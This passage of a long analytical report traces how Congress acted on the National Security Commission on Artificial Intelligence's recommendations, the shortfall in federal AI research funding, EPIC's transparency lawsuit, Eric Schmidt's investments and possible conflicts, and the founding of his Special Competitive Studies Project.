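Congress adopted more of the final report's recommendations in the defence law for 2022. The commission had wanted the secretary of defence to set objectives for AI by the end of 2021. Congress gave the secretary 180 days from late December 2021 to do so, and required measures of progress in areas such as staff skills, war games and logistics. It also ordered a plan for shared digital infrastructure and required training in new technologies for generals, admirals and senior civilians.

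The amount of money that came with these orders is less clear. CNBC put the sum for implementing the commission's recommendations at $75 million, but the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA* (2022) lists $75 million only for a missile-defence radar in Hawaii. It also lists an increase of $315 million for a defence-wide technology budget line, to carry out the commission's recommendations "among other activities". CNBC's figure could be part of that increase or come from another bill, so it remains unconfirmed. The $315 million was only an authorisation. The Pentagon had requested $874 million for all its AI activities that year, compared with the $8 billion a year that the commission wanted for defence AI research.

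**Computing for researchers.** The commission backed a national resource that would give researchers computing power and data. The 2021 law created only a task force to plan it. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024, following an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order a year later, but the pilot continued. Without its own statute, the pilot has a weaker claim on the budget and depends on what agencies can spare and on the administration's support. In May 2024 a group of senators was still asking Congress to pass such a statute, the CREATE AI Act.

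Congress spent more on semiconductors than the commission had asked for. The CHIPS and Science Act provided about $39 billion to subsidise factories, where the commission had proposed $15 billion, and about $11 billion for research at the Commerce Department, where the commission had proposed $19 billion for research and related work. The act appropriated this money directly. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants not yet paid to Intel into a government shareholding and took back control of up to $7.4 billion from the non-profit that ran the new national research centre.

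The "Science" half of the act mostly authorised spending and left the money to later appropriations, much of which never came. It gave a legal basis to a new NSF directorate for technology, the closest equivalent to the commission's proposed National Technology Foundation, though inside the existing agency. By 2024 that directorate was on the senators' list of underfunded accounts. The project's own review of federal AI budgets (SCSP, 2024) found that funding for the Energy Department's advanced computing programme had also fallen short of the authorised levels.

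The commission proposed a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university for government technologists, but Congress never founded it. In the defence law for 2023, Congress created a similarly named Defense Department programme, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which pays for scholarships at existing universities in return for a period of government work. Scholarships may well be the quicker way to recruit, since they don't require a new campus or faculty, but they don't give the government control over what students learn, which was a large part of the commission's idea.

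Congress did pass a smaller measure in the defence law for 2022, which required the federal personnel office to create or update job categories for software developers, software engineers and data scientists. Without such categories, agencies struggle to advertise these jobs accurately or to identify the employees who already do them.

**Immigration.** The commission's proposal for foreign graduates came closest to passing in February 2022, when the House approved a bill that would have exempted people with doctorates in science and engineering from the yearly limits on green cards. Negotiators left the exemption out of what became the CHIPS and Science Act. In June 2023 Schmidt still named high-skilled immigration as a priority for further work, and in their 2024 document the senators asked committees only to "consider legislation". In September 2025 President Trump restricted a related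 route, the H-1B visa for skilled workers, by imposing a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country.

**Export controls.** The commission had advised waiting for allies, but the Commerce Department acted alone in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the chipmaking equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023. The US government has since tightened some of its rules on chips and loosened others, but the restrictions on equipment have stayed in place. Before the commission proposed those restrictions, the first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced machines out of China.

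**White House coordination.** No president created the commission's proposed Technology Competitiveness Council. The AI initiative's office went into the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), one of the three bodies the council would have linked. OSTP's budget is $8 million, unchanged from fiscal year 2025 through the request for 2027, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Biden created a White House AI council in the October 2023 order that also led to the computing pilot, but the council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order. The commission's council would have cost only $2 million a year, so money was probably not the obstacle. A new presidential assistant for technology would have taken influence from the existing advisers, which may explain why nobody in the White House pushed for one.

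### The path to $32 billion

The table sets the yearly doubling that the commission proposed for civilian AI research against the official totals from NITRD.

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Official AI research total | Share of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | Not comparable | – |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion (actual) | 78% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.98 billion (enacted) | 37% |
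| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.32 billion (requested) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion (requested) | 9% |

The commission's targets for 2023 to 2026 add up to $60 billion, and the official figures add up to about $12 billion, a fifth of that. Most of the gap arose because the targets doubled each year while actual budgets barely changed.

Even these percentages are too high. NITRD describes its totals as "nondefense", but its list of agencies includes several parts of the Defense Department. The department began reporting its AI research for 2023, and GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* attributes most of that year's $1.8 billion rise in the wider computing research budget to this change in reporting. The table has no figure for 2022 for this reason, and the 78% for 2023 is partly a result of the same change.

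The 2025 figure can be roughly corrected to exclude defence spending. Federal Budget IQ, which analyses federal spending, breaks down that year's request for core AI research, meaning projects whose main subject is AI. It includes $314 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $233 million for the rest of the Defense Department. Subtracting both from the $3.32 billion leaves about $2.77 billion, or 17% of the commission's figure for the year. The true civilian share is probably a little lower, because the $3.32 billion also includes some defence money for projects that use AI but are mainly about something else.

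The $3.32 billion was also only a request. It matches CSIS's figure of about $3.3 billion for civilian AI research in 2025, so that figure is the president's request too. Congress instead held research funding at its 2024 level through a stopgap budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. For 2026, Congress gave the main research agencies more than the president had requested, so the final AI total may exceed $2.8 billion, but it would have to be more than eleven times that amount to reach the target.

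SCSP reached much the same conclusion in 2024, when it put federal spending at roughly $3 billion. It said outsiders find the totals hard to follow because agencies don't report authorisations and appropriations in a standard or timely way, and because stopgap budgets obscure where the money goes within a programme. It still defended the $32 billion as a goal, repeating the commission's comparison with biomedical research.

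How much harm the shortfall did depends on what the money was meant to achieve. SCSP acknowledged that American companies such as OpenAI and Google dominated the market and gave the country a strong advantage, without anything like the public money the commission had called for. Their success weakens the commission's warning if the goal was to have the leading AI models, but less so if it was to support research that companies have little reason to fund, such as work with no prospect of early returns. SCSP based its case for more spending on the second goal, and the companies' success does not show that this goal has been met.

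### The Senate roadmap of 2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine private forums on AI with more than 150 experts. Schmidt attended the first and gave a statement on national security at a later one. In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap that named the commission and urged Congress to reach its $32 billion spending level "as soon as possible".

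The senators kept the commission's figure but changed what it covered. The commission had proposed it for research and development in 2026, whereas the roadmap called for at least that much every year for "(non-defense) AI innovation" and set no date. The roadmap's priorities for closing the gap began with research across the civilian agencies and the underfunded science accounts, but also included new computers for the bureau that enforces export controls, modern software for government services, and election security grants. Spending on these priorities could therefore rise a lot without bringing AI research much closer to the commission's target.

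The senators suggested emergency appropriations to make up the difference. Congress can exempt emergency money from its ordinary spending limits, which made it attractive in 2024 because a budget deal the year before had capped other spending. But the roadmap was advice to Senate committees and had no legal force, and the next budget was the stopgap that froze research funding.

The Trump administration has since made AI a priority within a smaller research budget. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pledged $5 billion for AI in science in 2026 and confirmed that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The money is to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so at least some of it may displace other research. Even if the government spent all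 of it in one year, it would be less than a sixth of the target. The president's budget proposal for 2027 likewise includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers but would cut research outside defence by 10%, according to Buntz's *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (2026).

### Which measures were the commission's own

Many of the commission's recommendations that became law already had sponsors, so the commission did not necessarily cause their passage. Tiedrich, Farchadi and Lauber (2021), in *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI*, noted that many of the AI provisions in the 2021 law built on bills from the same Congress. Heinrich and two colleagues had introduced a Senate bill for a national AI initiative in May 2019, before the commission had recommended anything. By March 2020, the U.S. House of Representatives had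 its own version, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and for other purposes*, with sponsors from both parties.

The computing resource also had several origins. Stanford HAI says it played a leading role in shaping that part of the 2021 law. A pilot programme of AI data libraries in the 2022 law came from a bill by Senators Rob Portman and Jacky Rosen, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA*.

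Chips are the most valuable case and one of the most contested. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, a watchdog investigation, concluded from meeting records, lobbying disclosures and other documents that Schmidt and his proxies "played a major role" in shaping the CHIPS legislation, which the group says could benefit his investments. That claim covers Schmidt's whole network, including the commission, whose own part looks smaller. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the original CHIPS bill in June 2020, and Congress authorised the factory grants in the 2021 defence law, two months before the commission's final report. The 2020 bill already contained the 40% tax credit for chip factories that the commission later recommended; Congress settled on 25% in 2022. By 2021, the commission was mainly adding a security argument and a cost estimate to a campaign for money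 that was well under way. Its warnings about the supply of advanced chips may have helped that campaign, but Congress was also under pressure from the semiconductor industry, the carmakers' chip shortage and rivalry with China.

The commission's influence is easier to see in smaller provisions. In 2021 Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik proposed 11 amendments to the next year's defence bill to implement the commission's recommendations, and the House Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Langevin's office. Stefanik had sponsored the bill to create the commission in 2018. In the defence law for 2023, Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's work when setting rules for how agencies use AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*. The test of recruits' computational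 thinking also suggests the commission's influence, because few other groups were lobbying for ideas like it.

It is harder to establish whether such provisions passed in the commission's own wording. The only broad estimate is Schmidt's two-thirds, which he gave from memory in conversation, and he had an interest in the answer. Comparing the commission's published drafts with the enacted sections would test his estimate, although matching text would not show who had the idea.

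Commissions' claims to credit can also overlap, and the AI and Solarium commissions may both have contributed to the State Department's cyber bureaus. Rigler told The Batch that the department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the AI commission's concerns. The department replaced that bureau with its current one in 2022. At the 2023 event, Representative Mike Gallagher, who had co-chaired the Solarium commission, listed the current bureau among his own commission's biggest successes.

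At that event, Schmidt also described a kind of influence that can't be measured by counting laws. He said former commission staff who join the government become the commission's "emissaries". His example was a recent State Department meeting on AI, where one of the officials, Seth Center, had worked on the commission. He compared this to a rule in business that a company is likely to buy from you if one of your people works there.

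## 2019 to 2024: secrecy and Schmidt's investments during the commission

Many of the commission's proposals took shape in meetings closed to the public. The commissioners first met as a group on 11 March 2019 but held no public meeting until 20 July 2020, after the privacy group EPIC had sued the commission and won. The lawsuit also revealed that Schmidt had filed an unusually long financial disclosure, but not its contents. Journalists and campaign groups have since used business databases, tax returns and government emails to work out what he owned while he chaired the commission, and whether its advice could have made him richer.

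### EPIC's lawsuit

In February 2019, before the commission had met, EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's papers and first report, and for advance notice of its meetings and access to them. The department said it could not reply within FOIA's 20-day limit and refused to give the request priority. In September EPIC sent a similar request to the commission, then sued both bodies 16 days later, before the 20-day limit had passed. According to EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), the commission had unlawfully kept its meetings closed. EPIC counted at least 13 meetings and more than 100 briefings for which the commission had published no notices, agendas or minutes.

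At a hearing in October, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order the immediate release of records, because EPIC had not shown that a delay would cause irreparable harm. He also learned that the commission had received no other FOIA requests and had no system for handling them. The government argued that the commission did not need one because FOIA did not apply to it. McFadden told the two sides to argue that point first.

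He decided it in EPIC's favour on 3 December 2019. Congress had described the commission in the same words that define an agency in FOIA. In 1990 an appeals court had ruled that nearly identical wording made a nuclear safety board subject to FOIA. EPIC listed ten more bodies that Congress had created in similar words, including the Postal Service and the National Archives, all of which had web pages for FOIA requests. Congress had exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from both FOIA and FACA, but had given the AI commission no such exemption.

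The government urged the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to consider what the commission did rather than rely on the wording. Courts already exempt White House staff and offices that only advise the president from FOIA, because disclosure could interfere with the president's daily work. The government wanted to extend that test to bodies outside the White House whenever FOIA might upset the separation of powers. McFadden saw no such danger, because the government itself said the president had no control over the commission.

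On 1 June 2020, McFadden ruled that both laws applied to the commission, but he had to abandon a remark from his first ruling to do so. He had said in December that the commission would count as an agency even under the government's test, because it had "substantial independent authority". Earlier decisions suggested that a body with such authority could not also be an advisory committee under FACA, so the remark now supported the government's case. McFadden said the remark had not been necessary to his first ruling and did not bind him. After a closer look at the precedents, he concluded that the commission lacked such authority.

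EPIC lost three of its eight claims because of the change of view. It had brought them under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows suits only against agencies with independent authority. EPIC won its two FACA claims through a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty.

As a fallback, the government argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees, which would have brought the commission within FACA's exemption for bodies made up of federal staff and let the commissioners keep meeting in private. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this because members of a temporary body hold temporary jobs, and because people with day jobs who meet as a group every other month work intermittently, not part-time. McFadden also cited an appeals court's 1993 warning that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could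 hire ten private citizens for two days and call them employees.

### What became public

The commission now had to follow FACA's openness rules, although it could still withhold papers under FOIA's exemptions. EPIC (2020) reported that on 6 July the commission announced its first public meeting.

By then the commission had already sent Congress its interim report and its first set of formal recommendations. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, still expected the rulings to make a noticeable difference because Congress had extended the commission by a year. This expectation proved correct for the final report, which the commissioners approved after a series of public meetings and a comment period. The public had no comparable chance to influence the choice of subjects or the early recommendations.

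The commission released older records in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021, and EPIC describes each on its page about the case. The first batch, 105 pages long, included emails about a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised the European Union's data protection law. The commission had blacked out the correspondents' names. A later batch contained a report on Chinese surveillance that called the consequences "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as a "killer application" for AI. Another contained an outside group's presentation in favour of using AI to screen job applicants.

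These papers show what commissioners and staff were reading and hearing, but they are weaker evidence of what they believed. The emails between Schmidt and members of Congress are also limited evidence. EPIC (2021) said they illustrated a close relationship, but some closeness was to be expected because Congress had created the commission to advise it.

The November 2020 release bore most directly on conflicts of interest. The commission's general counsel, Michael Lueptow (2020), wrote in his covering letter that the commission was releasing 59 records (139 pages) and withholding 17 (155 pages). EPIC learned of Schmidt's 38-page ethics form from this release. Such forms usually run to about a dozen pages, so the length suggests that he had many holdings or outside positions. It does not show that any of them conflicted with his work, which only the ethics officials who read the form could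 judge.

The lawsuit could not reach some of the commission's work, because Congress had allowed the commission to add classified annexes to its reports. At a commission event in 2021, Schmidt said that a second team had worked on "the secret stuff" with a similar impact. Outsiders cannot check that claim or see who might have gained from the classified advice.

EPIC wanted access partly to argue for legal limits on AI. It asked the commission to propose binding restrictions, but the commission recommended risk assessments, audits and a task force to consider restrictions later. EPIC (2021) criticised the final report for this. The lawsuit won EPIC a hearing but had little visible effect on the commission's advice.

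### Investments in AI companies

In October 2022 CNBC published the first large count of Schmidt's AI investments. Its reporters searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, and found that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. CNBC found no indication that he had broken the law.

The total combines Schmidt's personal stakes with those bought by investment funds. CNBC's main example of a personal stake was Beacon, a company that uses AI to help shippers manage freight. Schmidt had disclosed the stake to the government, but the public did not know about it. An investor chooses his personal stakes and gains or loses directly from them, but his control over a fund's investments depends on his role in the fund. Schmidt was a founding partner of Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm that managed about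 $1.5 billion. He was a limited partner in Zetta Venture Partners, which normally means supplying money and sharing in the profits while others choose the companies. How much he put into the funds is not public.

According to *Eric Schmidt Inc.* (2023), which also uses a Crunchbase count, Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors made at least 57 AI investments while he ran the commission. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, which summarizes another outlet's reporting, gives the same number for all the funds that Schmidt runs or has a stake in. That is a larger group of investors, so one of the two articles probably mislabels the count. None of these totals is a count of companies that Schmidt chose to back.

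The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that promotes "America First" leaders and policies, published *Eric Schmidt Inc.*, according to the Sherbrooke Record. Its researchers compared his investments with federal contract data and found at least 12 companies with federal support. The table lists the four whose contracts they valued in dollars, and Beacon.

| Company | Schmidt's link | Federal contracts found by 2023 |
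|---|---|---|
| Beacon | Personal investment | None reported |
| Rebellion Defense | Innovation Endeavors | At least $1.8 million |
| Machina Labs | Innovation Endeavors | At least $4.8 million |
| Falkonry | Zetta Venture Partners | At least $7.5 million |
| Lilt | Zetta Venture Partners | $1.2 million |

These contracts total about $15 million across companies that also had many other investors, and the totals do not separate contracts signed during the commission from later ones. The news site Protocol reported that the Air Force had selected Rebellion Defense, which sells AI software to the military, to receive "up to $950 million" for work on a battle management system. That was a ceiling, and the $1.8 million in the contract data is a better guide to what the company had won.

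Schmidt's largest known interest in AI, his stake in Google's parent company, was much older than any of these investments. He, his family trust and his foundations still owned about $11.5 billion of its shares in 2023, and Google sells AI and computing services to the government. Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters of the final report, but Schmidt is not known to have done so.

The evidence linking the commission's advice to a particular company is weak. The Bull Moose Project's best example is Covariant, a robotics firm that the commission's final report mentioned favourably. Schmidt had invested in Radical Ventures, a fund that backed Covariant in 2020 and 2021. Such a mention may help a young company find customers, but there is no evidence that Schmidt put it there. In another case, DARPA chose Duality Technologies, which had money from a fund connected to Schmidt, to lead an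 encryption project in March 2021. Again, no evidence shows that he or the commission had any part in the choice.

*Eric Schmidt Inc.* also contains errors. It says Schmidt's conflicts "have never been disclosed", although he had filed the 38-page form with the government. It also says he left the Defense Innovation Board before he became the commission's chairman, but he held both posts at once.

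The more serious argument is about the general direction of the advice. In *Playing Both Sides*, an essay for EPIC, Ben Winters (2022) argued that people who stood to profit from public spending on AI had too much influence over the policy. He wrote that the commission asked for large sums for research and adoption but did little to protect people from the systems the money would pay for. He wanted Congress to fund independent oversight so the government would rely less on outside groups with conflicts of interest. As evidence, Winters listed Schmidt's interests, including Rebellion Defense, the software company Abacus.AI and a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. But the list also includes unpaid public posts, and one of the companies, SandboxAQ, became independent of Google's parent only in 2022, after the commission had closed.

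The overlap between Schmidt's investments and his advice is well documented. He may have shaped the advice to suit his investments, or he may have invested in AI companies and urged the government to spend more on AI because he believed it would transform the economy and warfare. Investment records cannot show which explanation is correct. Partly for this reason, conflict-of-interest rules require an adviser to step aside from certain decisions whatever his motives.

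In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to ask how the government had applied those rules. She said Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" and cited Protocol's finding that he and his business partners had together invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. She asked whether officials had given him or other commissioners waivers, whether they had told anyone to sell investments, and whether the department had known about Beacon. She also promoted a bill that would make agencies publish the recusals of advisory committee members and hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff.

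Austin may not have had all the answers, because the Defense Department was responsible for the Defense Innovation Board, on which Schmidt also served, while the commission was an independent body with its own general counsel. It is not known whether Schmidt received a waiver or withdrew from any of the commission's decisions. Warren's letter helps explain where CNBC's $75 million figure came from. She traced a sum of that size to the Senate's version of the defence bill for 2023, not to the law for 2022.

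In July 2023 a spokesperson for Schmidt said that he had volunteered his time to serve administrations of both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". That may well be true, but it does not contradict the critics' complaint, because the law required disclosure to ethics officials and kept the form from everyone else.

### The CHIPS Act

The spokesperson was replying to the Tech Transparency Project, which had investigated Schmidt's part in the CHIPS and Science Act. It found good evidence that he had lobbied for the act in the ordinary sense of the word. In 2019 Senator Chuck Schumer said he had "received input" from Schmidt on a $100 billion plan for technology research, which became a bill called the Endless Frontier Act. Schmidt signed letters in 2021 and 2022 asking for money for the chip industry. He told Nikkei Asia in July 2021, while he still chaired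 the commission, that it had "played a big role" in getting the wider package through the Senate.

The investigators also found chip investments. The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron, NXP, ON Semiconductor and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm that Schmidt founded, owned nearly a million shares in Navitas, which makes power chips. Schmidt did not mention a financial interest when he defended the bill in a letter to the Wall Street Journal in July 2022.

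The Tech Transparency Project inferred from this that the act could benefit his network of investments. That is reasonable for companies that build factories in the United States, but the link to his influence is weaker than it appears. Schmidt's early influence is best documented on research, the main subject of Schumer's bill, while the factory subsidies came from the Cornyn and Warner bill. Any gains on the foundation's shares belong to the foundation, which must use them for charitable purposes. They could increase the money Schmidt has to give away, and so his influence, without adding to his own fortune.

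The founders of America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investment fund for advanced technology, were planning it before the commission closed. In July 2021 Chris McGuire, a White House science official who had earlier worked for the commission, emailed the commissioner Gilman Louie about an "initiative" they had discussed, which was the fund. The two met on 4 August. Jordan Blashek of Schmidt Futures incorporated the fund on 1 September, a month before the commission's last day, and Louie became its president. The founders hoped to attract government money, and in registration papers they forecast $100 million in federal contracts by the end of 2023. A press release, since removed from the fund's website, listed Schmidt among its directors and main funders.

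So a serving commissioner discussed with the White House a fund that he would soon run and that planned to work in an area close to the commission's subject. It is not known whether he cleared this with ethics officials. The fund told the Tech Transparency Project that its founders had consulted "a number of relevant thought leaders and experts" beforehand. It said it had not lobbied for the CHIPS Act, although it paid a law firm at least $140,000 in lobbying fees in 2022. It also said it had neither applied for nor received money under the act, but did not say whether companies it backed might apply.

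### Hillhouse and the Beijing trip

Schmidt also had investments in China, the country that he and the commission were warning about. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024), the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder in 2019. The foundation later became the parent of Schmidt's private successor to the commission. Gaoling is a feeder fund, which collects money from investors and passes it to a master fund, in this case one run by the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse Capital.

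The foundation's tax filings document the investment, but what the money funded is disputed. The Tech Transparency Project said the master fund's holdings included Alibaba and Baidu, two large internet companies that develop AI, and Tuya, which makes software for connected devices. It also described other Hillhouse investments, including a $55 million funding round for Yitu, whose face recognition technology Chinese police use, and an AI fund set up with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Hillhouse made those other investments as a firm, and the foundation's money did not necessarily go into them.

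A Hillhouse spokesperson told Quartz that the feeder fund's money went into a portfolio of listed shares called HHLR, and that there were "no Chinese AI companies in this portfolio at all". Quartz asked whether that had also been true when Schmidt's foundation invested. The spokesperson did not answer at first, but later said that HHLR had never had any exposure to "pure AI companies". The word "pure" makes this a much narrower claim, because a portfolio could hold Alibaba, which sells goods online, and Baidu, which runs a search engine, and still contain no pure AI company. The Tech Transparency Project and Hillhouse could therefore both be right, if the project counts any company that develops AI and Hillhouse counts only those that do nothing else.

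Neither Schmidt nor Schmidt Futures immediately responded to Quartz. In 2023, when Bloomberg reported that the Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, a spokesperson said that a third-party manager made the investment decisions, not Schmidt or the foundation. That answer concerned a different foundation and different shares, and nobody has said publicly who chose the Hillhouse fund.

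The Chinese holdings fit poorly with the theory that Schmidt's advice served his portfolio. The commission called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and described Hillhouse itself as a "$60 billion behemoth" in its final report. If that advice affected Chinese technology shares, it would have lowered their price. The foundation also does not seem to have made much from the investment, which its most recent filing, in April 2024, valued at a little over $16 million. A charge of inconsistency fits better, since Schmidt warned officials about an industry while his foundation had money in it.

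The Tech Transparency Project's second finding concerns the use of government staff. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures emailed a research director at the commission, copying Bajraktari, about Schmidt's November trip to China. The employee asked whom Schmidt might meet to talk about AI "in a personal capacity". The director replied the same day that the staff would be "happy to help out". The Schmidt Futures employee then handed out tasks, including a one-page summary of interesting companies in Beijing and calls to former government contacts.

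Schmidt flew to China on 19 November, two weeks after the commission published its interim report. He returned on 24 November, two days later than the departure date he had given the commission's staff. He had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invests in Chinese AI companies, and appeared at a discussion with Neil Shen, then the head of Sequoia Capital's Chinese business. Four years later, a House committee opened an inquiry into Shen's firm over investments that the committee said had helped China's military and contributed to human rights abuses.

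Schmidt also met Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister. According to a summary by her research centre at Tsinghua University, he told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. The Tech Transparency Project presents these remarks as friendlier than his public warnings. But they are close to the commission's final report, which proposed a regular dialogue with China and opposed cutting all ties. The meeting could also have been useful to the commission's work, and it is hard for outsiders to separate official from personal business on such a trip.

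The emails matter because the Schmidt Futures employee made that distinction in writing. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Schmidt was a special government employee, and Justice Department guidance bars such employees from asking subordinates to use official time for anything but official duties. The emails show the request and the offer of help, but they do not show that Schmidt knew of the request or that the staff's suggestions led to any of the meetings. The government blacked out the names of the people who received the tasks, so it is unclear whether they worked for the commission, Schmidt Futures or both.

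## 2021 and 2022: the private successor and its first report

Schmidt announced the project on 5 October 2021, four days after the commission closed. It already had a name, a board and a chief executive, so the planning must have begun while the commission was still at work. Schmidt did not say when the planning began or whether commission staff took part.

### A subsidiary of Schmidt's foundation

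In its launch release, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund", meaning the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Schmidt is the fund's president, and he and his wife are directors. He also chairs the project's board of advisers. An advisory board can guide an organisation's work but normally has no legal power over the budget or the chief executive.

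Four former officials joined Schmidt on the board. Work had been the commission's vice chair. Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, and Michèle Flournoy had run defence policy at the Pentagon under President Obama. The fourth was Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who had appointed Schmidt to the commission while chairing the House Armed Services Committee. Thornberry left Congress in January 2021 and joined the board nine months later. He had been well placed to judge his appointee's work from outside, but he was now helping to continue it. Nothing suggests a bargain between the two men.

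Schmidt said the project was partly a way to repay a debt, since federal research agencies had helped pay for his graduate work in computer science. He also said his years on the Defense Innovation Board and the commission had convinced him that the government needed outside help to compete.

The project divided its work among six panels, on technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defence and intelligence. Each had its own staff and outside advisers. The project's *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022), the third of six panel papers, lists six staff members and four advisers, among them the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. According to its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), the project held 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts between October 2021 and August 2022.

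Unlike the commission, the project did not have to hold these meetings in public, which makes some of its evidence hard to check. The report cites a May 2022 panel meeting, along with published sources, for several claims about investment and government purchasing. An appendix lists contributors, but readers cannot tell who made which argument or whether anyone disagreed.

### Money and staff

The foundation's tax returns show only part of the project's budget. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022) lists $2,046,073 of spending on the project in 2021, about 3% of what the foundation paid out for charitable purposes that year. If the project spent it all in the last three months of the year, the yearly rate was about $8 million. That is not far below the $10 million planned for the commission's first year, although start-up costs make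 the comparison rough. The same return lists a larger sum, a $3 million grant, for America's Frontier Fund, the investment fund that the commissioner Gilman Louie went on to run.

The summaries of later returns in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* have no separate figure for the project, but they list the foundation's officers and best-paid employees, some of whom work for the project.

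| Year | Foundation's total spending | Paid project staff named | Their combined pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $78 million | 4 | $0.5 million |
| 2022 | $186 million | 6 | $2.3 million |
| 2023 | $375 million | 6 | $2.2 million |
| 2024 | $313 million | 2 | $0.8 million |

In 2024, better-paid people at Schmidt's other ventures took most of the places on the list. The numbers are not a headcount, so that year's drop does not mean that the project shrank. Bajraktari earned $579,500 in 2022 but is listed with no pay in 2024. He still runs the project, so he may have moved to another payroll.

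The project spent heavily on staff from the start. In 2022, the combined pay of the six named staff exceeded the foundation's total spending on the project in 2021. In both 2022 and 2023, the foundation's five highest-paid employees, excluding officers, all worked for the project.

Several had come from the commission, including Tara Rigler, its spokesperson, and Seth Center, who earned $331,775 in 2022 as a senior policy adviser. Schmidt later cited Center as one of the commission's "emissaries" at the State Department, but Center had worked for Schmidt's foundation between his jobs at the commission and the State Department.

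Private status also limited how much the project could lobby, and the foundation told the Internal Revenue Service that it had not tried to influence legislation in 2021.

### The Rockefeller model

Schmidt took the project's name and much of its design from the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller set up in 1956. Rockefeller was then president of his family's foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which paid for the work. He hired Henry Kissinger, a Harvard academic in his early thirties, to direct it. Panels of business leaders, scholars and former officials studied foreign policy, defence, the economy, education and the workings of democracy. Their reports came out one by one, and then together in 1961 in the book *Prospect for America*. A seventh panel, on the moral basis of national purpose, never published its report.

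The defence panel had the most influence. Rockefeller's team rushed out the panel's report in January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It called for a large arms build-up and warned that the Soviet Union could take the military lead within two years. The New York Times put the report on its front page, and President Eisenhower adopted many of its main proposals in his State of the Union address that month.

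Bajraktari told a Senate forum on AI in 2023 that he and Schmidt had founded the project at Kissinger's urging (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). Kissinger and Schmidt were already close, and their book on AI, written with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, appeared a month after the launch. In a letter that opens *Mid-Decade Challenges*, Kissinger wrote that in both periods the United States faced a rival that was catching up, and new technology was changing both the economy and warfare. He also thought that a private group could explain things to the public that a government might find hard to say. Schmidt and Bajraktari called the earlier study a "nearly perfect model" for the level of ambition they wanted.

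The two projects had very similar structures. A rich family's foundation paid for each, and each used expert panels to prepare an agenda for whoever governed next. Members of both went into government. Dean Rusk, who chaired Rockefeller's foreign policy panel, became secretary of state in 1961.

The differences matter more for judging the project's independence. The project took over the staff and unfinished business of a federal commission, which Rockefeller did not. His study ended after about four years, while the project was still publishing reports in December 2026. Rockefeller's panels spent much of their time on schools, welfare and democratic institutions. The project covers some of the same subjects but calls competition its "organizing principle", so it treats most domestic questions as part of the rivalry with China.

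The two donors also stood to gain in different ways. Rockefeller was elected governor of New York in November 1958 and explored a run for president soon afterwards, so the study helped prepare his platform. Schmidt has not run for office but invests in the industries that the project studies. Rockefeller's brother Laurance is a partial precedent for this, since he was an early investor in the aircraft maker McDonnell and sat on the defence panel that called for more weapons.

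The 1958 report is a model for the project, but its defence panel changed policy quickly on the basis of a Soviet threat that it had overestimated. By late 1961, American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. This error does not make the project's warnings about China wrong, but it shows that a study can influence policy without being accurate.

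### What was unusual about the succession

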